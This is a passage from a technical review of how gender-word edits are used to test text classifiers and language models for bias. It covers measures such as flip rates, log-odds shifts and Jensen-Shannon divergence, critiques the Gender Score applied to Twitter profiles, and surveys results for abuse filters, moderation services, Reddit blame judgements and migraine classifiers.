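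A language model that picks its words at random can also give different labels to the same text, so the flip rate barely responds to small effects. Suppose such a model flags the "man" version of the lunch post in 45% of runs and the "woman" version in 55%. If the tester runs each version once, the labels differ with probability 0.45 × 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.505. If the tester runs the "man" version twice, they differ with probability 2 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.495. A gender effect of 10 percentage points therefore raises the expected flip rate by only one point. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) show that, in general, the effect adds its own square to the flip rate that randomness alone would produce. They recommend testing whether flips in one direction are more common than flips in the other, though they note that such a test can miss effects that cancel out across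 cases.

### Why log-odds reveal what probabilities hide

The lunch post and the sleep post both shift by 0.40 in log-odds, but the lunch post shifts by 0.10 in probability and the sleep post by 0.016. The sleep post's score of 0.95 is saturated, meaning it is so close to 1 that it has little room to rise. For small changes, the shift in probability is roughly p(1 − p) times the shift in log-odds. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.05 at a score of 0.95. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of the language model Llama-2, gives a more extreme example. Raising a probability from 99% to 99.9999% adds less than one percentage point but requires an increase of 9.22 in log-odds.

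The argument for measuring in log-odds is that classifiers add up evidence on that scale. In a classifier with one fixed weight per word, replacing "man" with "woman" changes the log-odds by the difference between the two weights, whatever else the post contains. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) extends the result beyond such classifiers. Suppose a misleading cue S can take values such as "man" and "woman", and Y is the true label, with 1 for depressed and 0 for not depressed. Setting the cue to the value s then adds

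λ(s) = log [P(S = s | Y = 1) / P(S = s | Y = 0)]

to the log-odds that the rest of the text would produce. The two probabilities are the shares of depressed and other training posts that contain the cue s.

The proof uses Bayes' rule, which says that the odds of a label after new evidence equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of how common the evidence is under that label to how common it is under the other. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. For example, if "woman" appears in 6% of the depressed training posts and 4% of the others, then λ = log 1.5, or about 0.41. If "man" appears in 5% of both groups, its λ is zero, and changing "man" to "woman" raises the log-odds of the depressed label by 0.41 in every post.

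The result depends on three assumptions. The edit must change only the cue, the classifier must have learned the training data perfectly, and, among posts with the same label, the cue must be unrelated to the rest of the text. The last assumption often fails for real posts, because men and women may describe depression differently. In the invented example, the lunch and sleep posts fit the formula, but the gym post does not, since its log-odds fall. The classifier must be combining the gender word with the topic or responding to something other than gender. A tester who sees only the probabilities cannot easily tell this apart from saturation.

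Prabhakaran and colleagues found a correlation of −0.48 between a comment's original toxicity score and the average size of its shift. Saturation explains part of this, because comments with scores near 1 cannot rise much. But a constant shift in log-odds changes scores near 0.5 the most and scores near 0 only a little, so among low-scoring comments the shift in probability would grow with the original score. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that names matter more in comments with few signs of toxicity. This is plausible, but all their measures use probabilities, and shifts in log-odds would test the idea more directly.

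Log-odds can also mislead. Moves from 99% to 99.9999% and from 1% to 0.0001% are large in log-odds but will rarely change what a platform does with a post. Rounding also makes log-odds imprecise near the ends of the scale. A score rounded to 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, a range of 1.1 in log-odds, which is nearly three times the shift in the lunch post. Log-odds are the better evidence of whether a classifier uses a gender word, while probabilities and flip rates better show whether that use has consequences.

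### Regression and divergence

A regression on log-odds combines all the pairs into one estimate of how much gender matters. Yang and colleagues use the model

Δ = β × d + ε,

where Δ is the log-odds of the gender-swapped text minus those of the same text after a control edit (a paraphrase or an added irrelevant sentence), d is +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made the person male, and ε is whatever the swap's direction does not explain. The coefficient β is the average shift towards a label when a text becomes female, measured against the control edit. In the invented example, where every edit goes from "man" to "woman", β would be the mean of the three log-odds shifts, or 0.12, if a control edit left the scores of the "man" versions unchanged. It is a signed average, so it hides the opposite reaction to the gym post, as the mean signed shift does. Unlike the mean signed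 shift, it gives the sleep post as much weight as the lunch post.

Yang and colleagues applied the method to professional biographies of professors and nurses. They asked two language models for each person's profession and swapped the gender words. Changing the words from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which would take a score from 0.50 to 0.38. In the larger model, the swap raised the flip rate by only 0.7 percentage points more than a paraphrase did. Most answers had log-odds far from zero, with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed an answer.

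A tester does not always need a regression to measure the change in the score. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) fitted a more elaborate regression to language models' yes-or-no decisions about people of different ages, races and genders. Comparing each group's average log-odds with those of a baseline group gave very similar estimates. The score was the probability that the model gave to "yes" as its next word, divided by the sum of the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "no" has 0.20, the score is 0.60. With the same procedure, a language model can classify posts and give scores like those of a conventional classifier.

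When a classifier chooses among several labels, such as anger, sadness and joy, a shift in one score may miss much of the change. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares all the probabilities at once. If P and Q are the sets of probabilities for the two versions and M is their average, then

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with KL(P‖M) = sum over labels of P × log₂(P/M).

The KL term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The JSD is 0 when the two versions get identical probabilities and 1 when no label gets a probability above 0 in both. It is about 0.007 for the lunch post, 0.008 for the gym post and 0.001 for the sleep post.

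These values look tiny because the JSD grows roughly with the square of the shift when the shift is small. It has no sign, so it cannot show whether women or men get the higher score. For the same shift in log-odds, it is also smaller when scores are close to 0 or 1, so the sleep post's JSD is only a sixth of the lunch post's. Its advantage is that it captures changes that never cross a threshold, such as a move from 0.95 to 0.85, and in Yang and colleagues' simulations it detected small effects far more often than the flip rate did.

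### Uncalibrated scores and confidence in words

All measures based on the size of a shift rely on scores meaning the same thing across posts and classifiers. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the posts it scores at 0.8 belong to the category. Many classifiers are overconfident, and correcting them changes the size of the shifts. One common correction, temperature scaling, divides all log-odds by the same number. If that number is 2, the lunch post's scores change from 0.45 and 0.55 to 0.475 and 0.525, which halves the shift. The sleep post's scores change from 0.95 and 0.966 to 0.813 and 0.842, which raises the shift from 0.016 to 0.029. The direction of the shifts and the labels at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. A difference between two classifiers' average shifts may therefore reflect their confidence more than their use of gender.

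The problem is worse when the score is a number that a language model writes in its answer, such as "confidence: 95". Mayilvaghanan and colleagues used such numbers, from 0 to 100, when they tested how 18 language models judged call-centre staff. These numbers are coarse because models reuse a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence in answers to exam questions and mathematical problems. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote "100" in 68% of cases. A rating of 100 has infinite log-odds, so a shift cannot be calculated on the log-odds scale. A model that favours round numbers would probably write "95" for both versions of the sleep post.

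The number a model writes may also not reflect its internal assessment. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a signal inside language models that tracks whether their answers are correct, but this signal was almost unrelated to the confidence the models stated. A gender word could therefore change a model's internal assessment without changing the number it writes, or change the number without changing the assessment.

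Studies of calibration have mostly found that probabilities read from the model are better calibrated than the confidence it states. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had language models rate texts on 14 qualities, such as politeness and formality. They measured the calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that were right. In four open models, the error was between 0.43 and 0.54 for stated confidence, and between 0.18 and 0.23 for the probability of the words in the rating. But when they asked the model whether its rating was correct and read the probability of "True", the error was between 0.36 and 0.69. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), stated confidence was worse than word probability on exam questions in African languages (0.56 against 0.43)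 but about as good in English. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), a study of automated marking, found the lowest error for stated confidence.

None of these studies tested gender edits, for which coarse scores are a bigger problem than poor calibration. If the same error affects both versions of a post, the direction of the shift can still be right. But a score that stays at 95 cannot show a shift, and a jump from 90 to 95 may exaggerate a small one. Probabilities read from the model reflect small changes, so they are stronger evidence even when they are badly calibrated.

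The probability a model gives to an answer also depends on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the probability that five models gave to identical answers in different contexts. It averaged 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The choice of prompt could determine whether stated confidence or word probability looked better calibrated. A gender-word test must therefore use the same prompt for both versions of a post, since probabilities from different prompts are not comparable.

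Some companies, such as Claude's developer in an example from Yang and colleagues, do not release these probabilities. A tester can then run each version many times and use the share of runs in which the model applies the label. This takes many runs. With 100 runs per version and a true share near 0.5, the difference between the two shares has a standard error of about 0.07, so the lunch post's shift of 0.10 could easily be chance. Averaging over many posts reduces the error, but shifts in opposite directions can again cancel out.

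## Adding "man" and "woman" to Twitter profile texts: one experiment examined

*Women Wearing Lipstick* (Sabir and Padró, 2023) studies programs that write captions for photographs. It mainly examines whether an object in a photograph, such as a lipstick or a skateboard, makes such a program more likely to mention a woman or a man. Sabir and Padró developed a measure called the Gender Score for this purpose, and in an appendix they applied it to short texts by Twitter users. The appendix table, which at first sight looks like a gender-word test on tweets, gives three numbers for each text, under the headings "+ man", "+ woman" and "GT confidence".

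The values 0.04, 0.19 and 0.99 in the row "be without fear" do not mean that a classifier's confidence fell sharply when someone added a gender word.

### The users and their labels

The texts come from a public collection of about 20,000 Twitter users that the crowdsourcing company CrowdFlower compiled. *Real-Time Inference of User Types* (Karbasian, Purohit and colleagues, 2018) reports that each row contains a username, one random tweet, the user's profile and picture, and details such as location and link colour. CrowdFlower asked workers to open the profile and judge whether it belonged to a man, a woman or a brand. *Demographics in Social Media Data for Public Health Research* (Cesare, Grant and colleagues, 2017) reports that three workers judged each profile and an algorithm turned their answers into a confidence figure.

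Sabir and Padró worked with a subset of this collection and don't explain how they chose it. The table's first column is headed "Tweets", but many entries read like profile bios, for example "BSc economics graduate".

### How the Gender Score works

The calculation starts with a version of the text that contains "man" or "woman". The language model GPT-2 assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the average of these probabilities is the starting value, P(g). P(g) reflects how usual the wording is, not how likely a man or a woman is to have written it.

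A program called KeyBERT then picks a keyword from the text, such as "family". P(c) is the probability that the keyword completes its sentence. "Coffee" is a fairly predictable ending for "Let's grab", so its P(c) would be high.

In the last step, another program, Sentence-BERT, measures how close the gendered text and the keyword are in meaning. The result, sim, is 1 for identical meanings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The Gender Score combines the three numbers:

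Gender Score = P(g)^a, with a = [(1 − sim) / (1 + sim)]^(1 − P(c)).

P(g) lies between 0 and 1, so an exponent below 1 raises it. High similarity pushes the exponent towards 0 and the score towards 1. If the similarity is 0, the exponent is 1 and the score stays at P(g). The score also approaches P(g) as P(c) approaches 1, because a highly predictable keyword carries little information.

In an invented example, P(g) is 0.05 for both versions of a text and P(c) is 0.1. If the similarity between the "man" version and the keyword is 0.3, the fraction is 0.7/1.3, or 0.538. Raising it to the power 0.9 gives an exponent of 0.573, so the score is 0.05^0.573, or about 0.18. If the similarity for the "woman" version is 0.4, the exponent is 0.466 and the score is about 0.25.

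The gap also depends on the other inputs. With a more predictable keyword (P(c) = 0.5), the same two similarities give scores of 0.11 and 0.14. The scores can also differ for reasons unrelated to the keyword. If both similarities are 0.3 but P(g) is 0.05 for "man" and 0.06 for "woman", the scores are 0.18 and 0.20. This matters because GPT-2 chose "man" 70% to 80% of the time when Sabir and Padró hid the gender word in captions and used GPT-2's probability alone to choose between the two. The appendix gives only the final scores for the Twitter texts, so a reader can't tell which input produced a gap.

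### The formula's origin in psychology

Blok, Medin and Osherson (2003) devised the formula in *Probability from similarity* to estimate how far a fact about one thing should raise belief in the same fact about another. Sabir, Moreno-Noguer and colleagues (2022), who applied it to captions in *Belief Revision based Caption Re-ranker with Visual Semantic Information*, give the example that if tigers can bite through wire, jaguars probably can too, because the two are alike. An example from Blok and colleagues best shows the role of P(c). We already expect newborn elephants to weigh at least an ounce, so learning that they do should barely change our belief that newborn rats do too.

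In the formula's original setting, eighteen students estimated the chance that graduates of one college earn high starting salaries, given that graduates of another do. Their average estimates for 20 such questions correlated at 0.99 with the formula's predictions. This is strong evidence, but only about one narrow kind of question, and Blok and colleagues call their formulas tentative.

The Twitter experiment doesn't meet the conditions they set. Their formula needs two things of the same kind and a statement that could be true of either, as with two colleges and their graduates' salaries. A text containing "man" and the keyword "family" are not such a pair. The formula also assumes that the evidence supports the conclusion, so its result never falls below the starting value. "Beard" could slightly raise the score of a "woman" version but never lower it.

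In the captioning work, a separate program detects the object in the photograph, so the object can add information that the caption lacks. The Twitter keyword, however, comes from the text itself, and GPT-2's probability already reflects it. The Gender Score of a tweet is therefore better read as a measure of how strongly a gender word is associated with the rest of the text than as a probability.

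### The scores for individual texts

The nine rows below, from a table of nearly sixty, range from the text that leans most towards "woman" to the one that leans most towards "man". The gap is the "+ woman" score minus the "+ man" score. Eight of the nine have a "GT confidence" of 0.99, and the text about livestreams has 0.35.

| Text | Gap | "+ man" | "+ woman" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "be without fear" | +0.15 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
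| "author of novels filled with family drama and romance" | +0.12 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| "Left my hometown in search of myself" | +0.07 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| "I am a web and iOS developer" | +0.01 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| "BSc economics graduate" | none | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "I love anything related to gaming" | −0.01 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| "I love music and watching livestreams" | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| "Let's grab coffee" | −0.03 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
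| "My life is inspired by actual events" | −0.06 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Sabir and Padró conclude that some keywords have a strong bias, linking "novel", "beauty" and "hometown" to women, and "gaming", "coffee" and "inspiration" to men. The rows support this unevenly. The text about gaming leans towards men by 0.01, and one about a beauty blog leans towards women by 0.02. In more than half of the rows, the two scores are equal or 0.01 apart.

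The novelist's text has a clear gap of 0.12, but it also mentions family and romance, so "novel" may not be responsible. Family is a more likely cause, because two other texts that mention it also lean towards women, one about loyalty making a family (0.17 and 0.27) and one about nothing being more important than family (0.10 and 0.16). Together the three texts suggest a pattern, but they are very few. Sabir and Padró warn that several strongly gendered phrases in one text can distort the score.

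The largest gap in these rows is for "be without fear", which has no obvious connection with women. The formula can produce a gap this large from modest inputs. If both versions started at 0.04 and the keyword had a probability of 0.1, similarities of 0 for "man" and 0.35 for "woman" would give exactly 0.04 and 0.19. Sentence-BERT has little information to use in a three-word text, so I would not read a stereotype about courage into this row.

 

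Sabir and Padró also calculate each gender's share of the total for the whole subset. Counting how often the keywords appear with users labelled as men or women gives 0.55 for men and 0.44 for women, while the Gender Score gives 0.50 and 0.49. In the captioning experiments, the average Gender Score also gave men a share of 0.50 or 0.51 for all seven programs, although counting gave them 0.66 to 0.69. Averaging a "man" and a "woman" version of the same texts seems to give a near-even split whatever the data contain, so the even split doesn't show that the score is the fairer measure.

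### What the three columns measure

The first two columns come from GPT-2 and Sentence-BERT, which were trained on other text, not on the Twitter users or the workers' labels. A classifier limited to "man" and "woman" would give probabilities that add up to 1, but the novelist's two scores add up to 0.56 and the economics graduate's to 0.

"GT" stands for ground truth, the answer that researchers treat as correct. The third column gives the confidence in the human labels, which doesn't depend on GPT-2 or either added word. Most of its values are 0.99, and several others are close to two thirds or one third, as expected when three workers vote.

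The workers could see the whole profile, so a value of 0.99 doesn't mean that the text reveals the user's gender. Computers do much worse with words alone. Karbasian and colleagues trained a classifier on the tweets and profile descriptions of users labelled with full confidence. It chose correctly between man, woman and organisation 62% of the time, compared with 40% for always choosing "woman". In *NTDS project*, a machine-learning exercise on the same collection, classifiers were 60% to 65% accurate using text and 80% to 85% accurate using the content of profile pictures.

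The gaps also aren't bias in the sense of reliance on a misleading cue, because the labels are the users' genders. The text classifiers in *NTDS project* were right to rely on "father" and "man" as strong signs of a male user and on "mom" and "girl" as signs of a female one. A gender classifier that ignored an added "I am a woman" would be faulty.

Even as a measure of association, the Twitter table is limited because it has no score for a neutral word. In the captioning experiments, Sabir and Padró also scored "person", and its average was higher than that of "man" or "woman" for all seven programs. Without such a score for the Twitter profiles, the novelist's 0.34 for "woman" may be above or below what a neutral word would have scored. Sabir and Padró also give no significance test for these rows.

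### What a sensitivity test would need

A tester could reuse the texts but would need a classifier whose correct label doesn't depend on gender, such as the invented depression classifier. One profile, whose writer hopes to "stop crying over people who aren't worth it", has a Gender Score of 0.21 for both "man" and "woman". The tester would run it through the classifier unedited, then with "I am a man", "I am a woman" or, as a control, "I am a person" added in front.

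A stricter control changes as much of the text as the gender swap does. In their test on medical exam questions, Yang and colleagues paraphrased a sentence so that the share of changed tokens was the same as in the swap. Compared with this control, the swap had a significant effect on the larger of two language models but not on the smaller one. The tester would also have to repeat the comparison on many randomly chosen texts and check whether the gap between "man" and "woman" is larger than chance would produce.

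A separate, simpler test of whether the Gender Score can predict gender would be to take the higher of the two scores as a guess and count how often it matches the workers' label. Sabir and Padró report no such accuracy figure for the Twitter users. To be useful, the guesses would have to be right clearly more than half the time, since always guessing "woman" would be right for 52% of the men and women in Karbasian and colleagues' version of the data.

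## What gender edits have shown in classifiers of social media posts

The table of Twitter profiles shows how closely a gender word fits the rest of a text. Other researchers have run edited posts through working classifiers, mostly abuse filters and health screens, and recorded whether the labels changed. Their texts, edits and measures differ, so the sizes of their results are only roughly comparable. Few of these studies used a control edit.

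### What the training data predict for abuse filters

In 2018 Park and colleagues tested abusive language detectors on template sentences in male and female versions. Citing this work, Sobhani and Delany note that detectors can learn a misleading cue from the standard training sets, because words such as "women" and "feminism" often occur in the sexist comments in those sets.

Sobhani and Delany's counts allow a rough estimate of how strong the cue is. They used their pattern method to find the share of texts about women and about men under each label in several training sets. If a classifier learned nothing about gender except these shares, the formula for λ(s) would give the change in log-odds that each gender would cause. The difference between the two changes is the predicted effect of changing "man" to "woman".

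| Training set and its two labels | Texts about women | Texts about men | Predicted change in log-odds, "man" to "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 tweets, offensive / other | 25.2% / 11.5% | 9.5% / 4.3% | −0.01 |
| 24,000 tweets, offensive / other | 12.0% / 5.1% | 9.0% / 11.4% | +1.09 |
| 35,000 posts from several sites, offensive / other | 18.0% / 9.0% | 18.0% / 14.0% | +0.44 |
| 2 million texts, positive / negative | 5.0% / 4.0% | 5.0% / 4.0% | 0 |

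In the first set, texts about women and texts about men are each 2.2 times as common among the offensive tweets as among the others. A classifier trained on this set would pass a test that swaps "man" and "woman". But inserting either word into a post that mentions nobody would add about 0.8 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 0.30 to 0.48. In the second set, only texts about women are disproportionately labelled offensive, and changing "man" to "woman" would raise a score of 0.30 to 0.56.

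These predictions are crude, because the pattern method mislabels many texts about men and a neural network also learns from the words around a gender word. Still, two abuse filters that differ only in their training tweets could give very different results on the same test.

### Abuse filters trained on tweets and comments

Sobhani and Delany's counts concern the people a text mentions, while Marcé and Poliak (2022) asked whether the author's gender matters in *On Gender Biases in Offensive Language Classification Models*. They trained three classifiers on tweets that people had labelled as offensive or not. The simplest was a bag-of-words network, which averages the words of a tweet and ignores their order. The second was a BiLSTM, which reads the words in order, both forwards and backwards. The third was BERT, a larger network that its developers had already trained on a lot of general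 text.

Marcé and Poliak then put an author in front of each of 860 test tweets, as in "Vanessa tweeted", followed by the original tweet. They used 100 names that American parents give mostly to girls, 100 given mostly to boys, six given to both, and six pronouns or phrases such as "she" and "someone". This made 182,320 edited tweets.

All three classifiers flagged slightly more tweets with a male author's name than with a female one. The difference was 0.46 percentage points for the bag-of-words network, 0.35 for the BiLSTM and 0.49 for BERT. The neutral names, a partial control, suggest that adding any name mattered about as much as its gender, or more. The bag-of-words network flagged 24.8% of the original tweets, 26.6% of those with a male name, 26.1% with a female name and 26.4% with a neutral one. Adding Vanessa as the author of the tweet "You are missing brains?" lowered BERT's score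 from 0.839 to 0.755, while Matthew lowered it to 0.756 and the neutral name Oakley to 0.736.

This finding of almost no gender bias is weaker evidence than the number of edited tweets suggests. The bag-of-words network and the BiLSTM each gave exactly the same average change in score for 158 of the 212 names and pronouns. These two networks probably could not distinguish most of the names, and a classifier that treats Vanessa and Matthew as the same word cannot show a gender bias between them. BERT did distinguish the names, so its small gender gap is better evidence.

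The result may not hold for language models either. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) describes a similar edit that uses ethnicity instead of gender. Four language models changed some of their hate-speech labels when the text stated or hinted at the speaker's ethnicity, and the share that changed varied with the ethnicity, the kind of marker and the size of the model.

Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, tested gender alongside other identities. They started from BERTje, a Dutch BERT model, trained on comments from Twitter and other Dutch sites. They made test sentences by filling 34 very short templates, half harmless (such as "hug ___") and half toxic (such as "destroy ___"), with each of 85 Dutch terms for social groups. The gender terms included the words for "woman", "man", "transgender" and "non-binary", so the gender figures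 mix several kinds of swap.

The measure is the average difference between the labels given to two versions of a post, where 0 means identical treatment. Since a label is either toxic or not, the figures can be read roughly as the share of pairs whose labels differ.

| Identity in the sentence | Harmless templates | Toxic templates |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Gender | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Skin colour | 0.26 | 0.31 |
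| Nationality | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Religion | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Sexuality | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Ideology | 0.46 | 0.01 |

In harmless sentences, swapping a gender term changed the classifier's label about a sixth as often as swapping a term for sexuality. In toxic sentences, gender no longer ranked near the bottom for label changes, because the classifier called almost every sentence about religion, sexuality or ideology toxic whichever term it contained.

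Bauer and colleagues then retrained the classifier on posts with identity terms swapped in four different ways. With all four, the measure fell from 0.07 to zero on harmless gender sentences but rose from 0.10 to between 0.21 and 0.25 on toxic ones. The average of the two gender figures therefore rose from 0.085 to between 0.105 and 0.125, while the average for all identities fell from 0.24 to between 0.10 and 0.16. Retraining helped most groups but slightly worsened the treatment of gender. Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic swaps added noise to the training data. They used no control edit, and a four-word template does not represent a real post well.

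### Commercial services and language models as moderators

*Lost in Moderation* tested moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Jigsaw's Perspective, using more than five million queries in 2024. In one experiment, the auditors replaced a word for a disadvantaged group with a word for the corresponding dominant group and compared the two scores. They used 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs made from HateXplain, a collection of short posts written by people.

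Texts about women tended to get slightly higher hate scores than their counterparts. This effect was much smaller than the one for lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people, which was the largest and appeared in every service and both sets of texts. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall. Scores shifted more in harmless texts than in hateful ones, possibly because hateful texts already score near the top of the scale. The shifts also varied more in real posts than in templates, because the effect of an identity word in a real post depends on the surrounding text. The auditors had no control edit, and the companies may have changed their services since.

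Another experiment in the same audit estimated how much each word contributed to a wrong label. In hateful HateXplain posts that Google's service failed to flag, "feminine" and "girls" were among the words that lowered the score most. A female word can therefore raise a moderation service's hate score for a harmless post and lower it for a hateful one.

In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four language models on hateful statements that were identical except for the group they named. Two of the models missed statements about women more often than the average for six other groups, such as Muslims and disabled people. A third, GLM-5.3-Flash, missed them 1.6 percentage points more often than that average, and the fourth missed hardly any statements about women. Wang and Song didn't include statements about men, so the result doesn't show whether the models protect women less than men.

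The models also had to give reasons, which Wang and Song compared within each template. Hy4 Preview missed the statement about women in 30 templates. In 22 of them, it described the statement as personal or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status when the same words were about at least one other group. DeepSeek Flash did this in 9 of the 16 templates where it missed the statement about women. GLM-5.3-Flash called a threat to murder "that woman" a "hyperbolic expression of frustration" but called the same threat against "that trans person" hateful.

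One could partly defend the models because "that woman" is the ordinary way to refer to one person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the group. But Hy4 Preview also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is about women in general. The models' stated reasons are weaker evidence than their labels, because a stated reason may not be what produced the answer, and Wang and Song sorted the reasons by fixed word patterns instead of reading them.

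They then added a definition of hate speech to the prompt that listed sex among the protected characteristics. The excess of missed statements about women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 Preview and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek Flash, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. Because the definition left out immigration status, Hy4 Preview's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and its output gave their absence from the list as the reason. The models' leniency about hostility to women therefore doesn't seem to come from a lack of information that sex is a protected characteristic.

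All four models come from Chinese companies, and the test sentences are in English. Other companies' models may behave differently.

### Blame in Reddit disputes

The largest recent test on real posts concerns blame, a judgement close to those moderators make about quarrels between users. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) used 11,270 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. They kept only posts that involve one other person, state both people's genders and had at least 70% agreement among readers. The posts average about 350 words, much longer than a tweet.

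GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rewrote every post in four versions, with a male or female writer in conflict with a man or a woman. Four other models then judged whether the writer was at fault. This design separates the effect of the writer's gender from that of the other person's, whereas swapping every gender word would change both at once. Each post gives four comparisons, two that change only the writer's gender and two that change only the other person's.

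| Model | Writer found at fault | Verdicts that changed with gender | Changes that favoured the woman | Odds of blame when the writer becomes a woman | Odds of blame when the other person becomes a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill | 4% | 6.3% | 64% | × 0.74 | × 3.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 18% | 10.7% | 73% | × 0.65 | × 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8% | 5.2% | 73% | × 0.48 | × 8.1 |
| Qwen-32B | 25% | 19.1% | 64% | × 0.91 | × 2.7 |

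All four models judged the writer of a post more leniently if the writer was a woman, and more harshly if the writer's conduct affected a woman. The second effect was much larger. In one post, the writer had refused to move near a partner's university because the degree seemed unlikely to justify the cost. When the writer was a man with a boyfriend, all four models excused him. When the boyfriend was changed to a girlfriend, three of them blamed him.

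The odds ratios in the last column are large even though only a modest share of verdicts changed, because the regression estimates the odds for an individual post and most posts are far from the borderline. If a model has a 0.5% chance of blaming the writer, multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises the chance to only 4.4%. A plainer measure is the number of changes that favoured women minus the number that favoured men, as a share of all comparisons. It was 1.7% for DeepSeek, 2.4% for Llama, 4.8% for GPT-5 mini and 5.2% for Qwen.

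The share of verdicts that changed with gender is hard to interpret because the models don't always give the same answer to the same text. Sharma and colleagues had each model judge the four versions of 150 posts five times. GPT-5 mini's answers matched its own majority verdict in 90% to 93% of runs. With five runs, that means two runs on an identical text would disagree at least 10% of the time, which is about how often its verdicts changed with gender. Llama's answers matched its majority verdict in 98% to 99% of runs, so chance alone would change at most about 4% of its verdicts. Random changes should favour men and women equally often, so the consistent tilt towards women in all four models is stronger evidence of a gender effect than the share of changed verdicts.

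Sharma and colleagues had no paraphrase as a control edit, but they compared rewritten versions with one another, so any effect of rewriting itself should largely cancel out. Changing one person's gender in a romantic conflict also turns a same-sex couple into a different-sex one or the reverse, and a model might be reacting to that. They checked this with the 6,855 posts that were clearly not about romance, where making the other person a woman still multiplied the odds of blame by 2.1 to 4.2. The effect of the writer's gender remained clear in three models and became too small to distinguish from chance in Qwen. Some of the overall effect therefore comes from the kind of couple, but most models lean the same way without it.

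The difference between the two roles may be slightly exaggerated. In a check of 50 rewrites, the text expressed the other person's intended gender every time, but the writer's only 92% of the time. A rewrite that fails to make the writer a woman can't reveal whether a classifier is lenient towards her, but an 8% error rate is too small to account for the gap between the two columns.

Sharma and colleagues also asked the models to rate the other person on scales from 1 to 10. The models rated sympathy for a woman 0.42 to 0.50 points higher than for a man in the same position, and rated her less responsible for the conflict. These shifts are small, and they were more closely associated with changed verdicts in some models than in others.

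A gender edit can move a verdict closer to the truth. Reddit readers had blamed the writer in 44.3% of the posts where Llama excused the writer when the other person was a man but blamed the writer when the other person was a woman, compared with 17.4% of the posts where its verdict stayed the same. All four models were lenient to begin with, and in many cases their verdicts matched the readers' only when the other person was a woman. Whichever verdict was right, the fault is that the models judged the writer differently depending on the other person's gender.

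### Sentiment and emotion

Most of the evidence on sentiment classifiers comes from sentences written for testing, such as Kiritchenko and Mohammad's templates and the sentence pairs that a language model wrote for Kardkovács and colleagues. In both studies, the gaps between genders were mostly small. Prabhakaran and colleagues edited real comments, but they inserted celebrities' names, which convey much more than gender.

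Sobhani and Delany's counts suggest that gender words should have little effect on classifiers trained on ordinary sentiment data. In their set of 2 million texts, those about women are as common as those about men under both the positive and negative labels, so nothing in these counts would lead a classifier to score "she" and "he" differently. A classifier might slightly favor any text that mentions a man or woman, because people appear a little more often in the positive texts, but swapping "she" and "he" would not reveal this. Emotion labels are different because stereotypes link anger and fear to particular genders, which a count of positive and negative texts would miss.

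### Migraine, stress and depression

Health classifiers often look for posts in which people describe their own illness. In *Generalizable Natural Language Processing Framework for Migraine Reporting from Social Media*, Guo, Rajwal and colleagues (2022) trained six networks on tweets to tell such reports from news, advertisements and general remarks about migraine. Clinicians labelled 5,750 tweets and about 300 Reddit posts. BERTweet, which had already been trained on English tweets, did best on the tweets. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive labels that are right with the share of true reports it finds, was 0.90 on both Twitter and Reddit.

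To test for gender bias, Guo and colleagues changed the gender words in test posts and checked whether the label changed and whether the network gave the gender word a different weight in its decision. No label changed, and they describe the differences in weight as trivial. They concluded that the classifier was not biased towards either gender.

The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Guo and colleagues examined 5% of the test tweets (about 54) by hand and don't report how many contained a gender word. An event that never occurs in 54 trials could still have a true rate as high as about 5.5%, which is more than the gender effect in some of the larger studies. Guo and colleagues also used no control edit and don't report scores before and after the gender edit, so a shift that didn't cross the threshold would not appear.

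Their examples show that gender swaps on real posts can vary widely. In one tweet, "nearly every girl says this" became "nearly every man says this", which changes the age as well as the gender. In a Reddit post, the person with migraine was writing about Asher, a pet with "soft toe beans", and the edit changed the pet from male to female. In another, a husband who taught a student with migraine became a wife, and the young woman in the class became a young man. Only the first edit relates to the gender of the person who reports the migraine.

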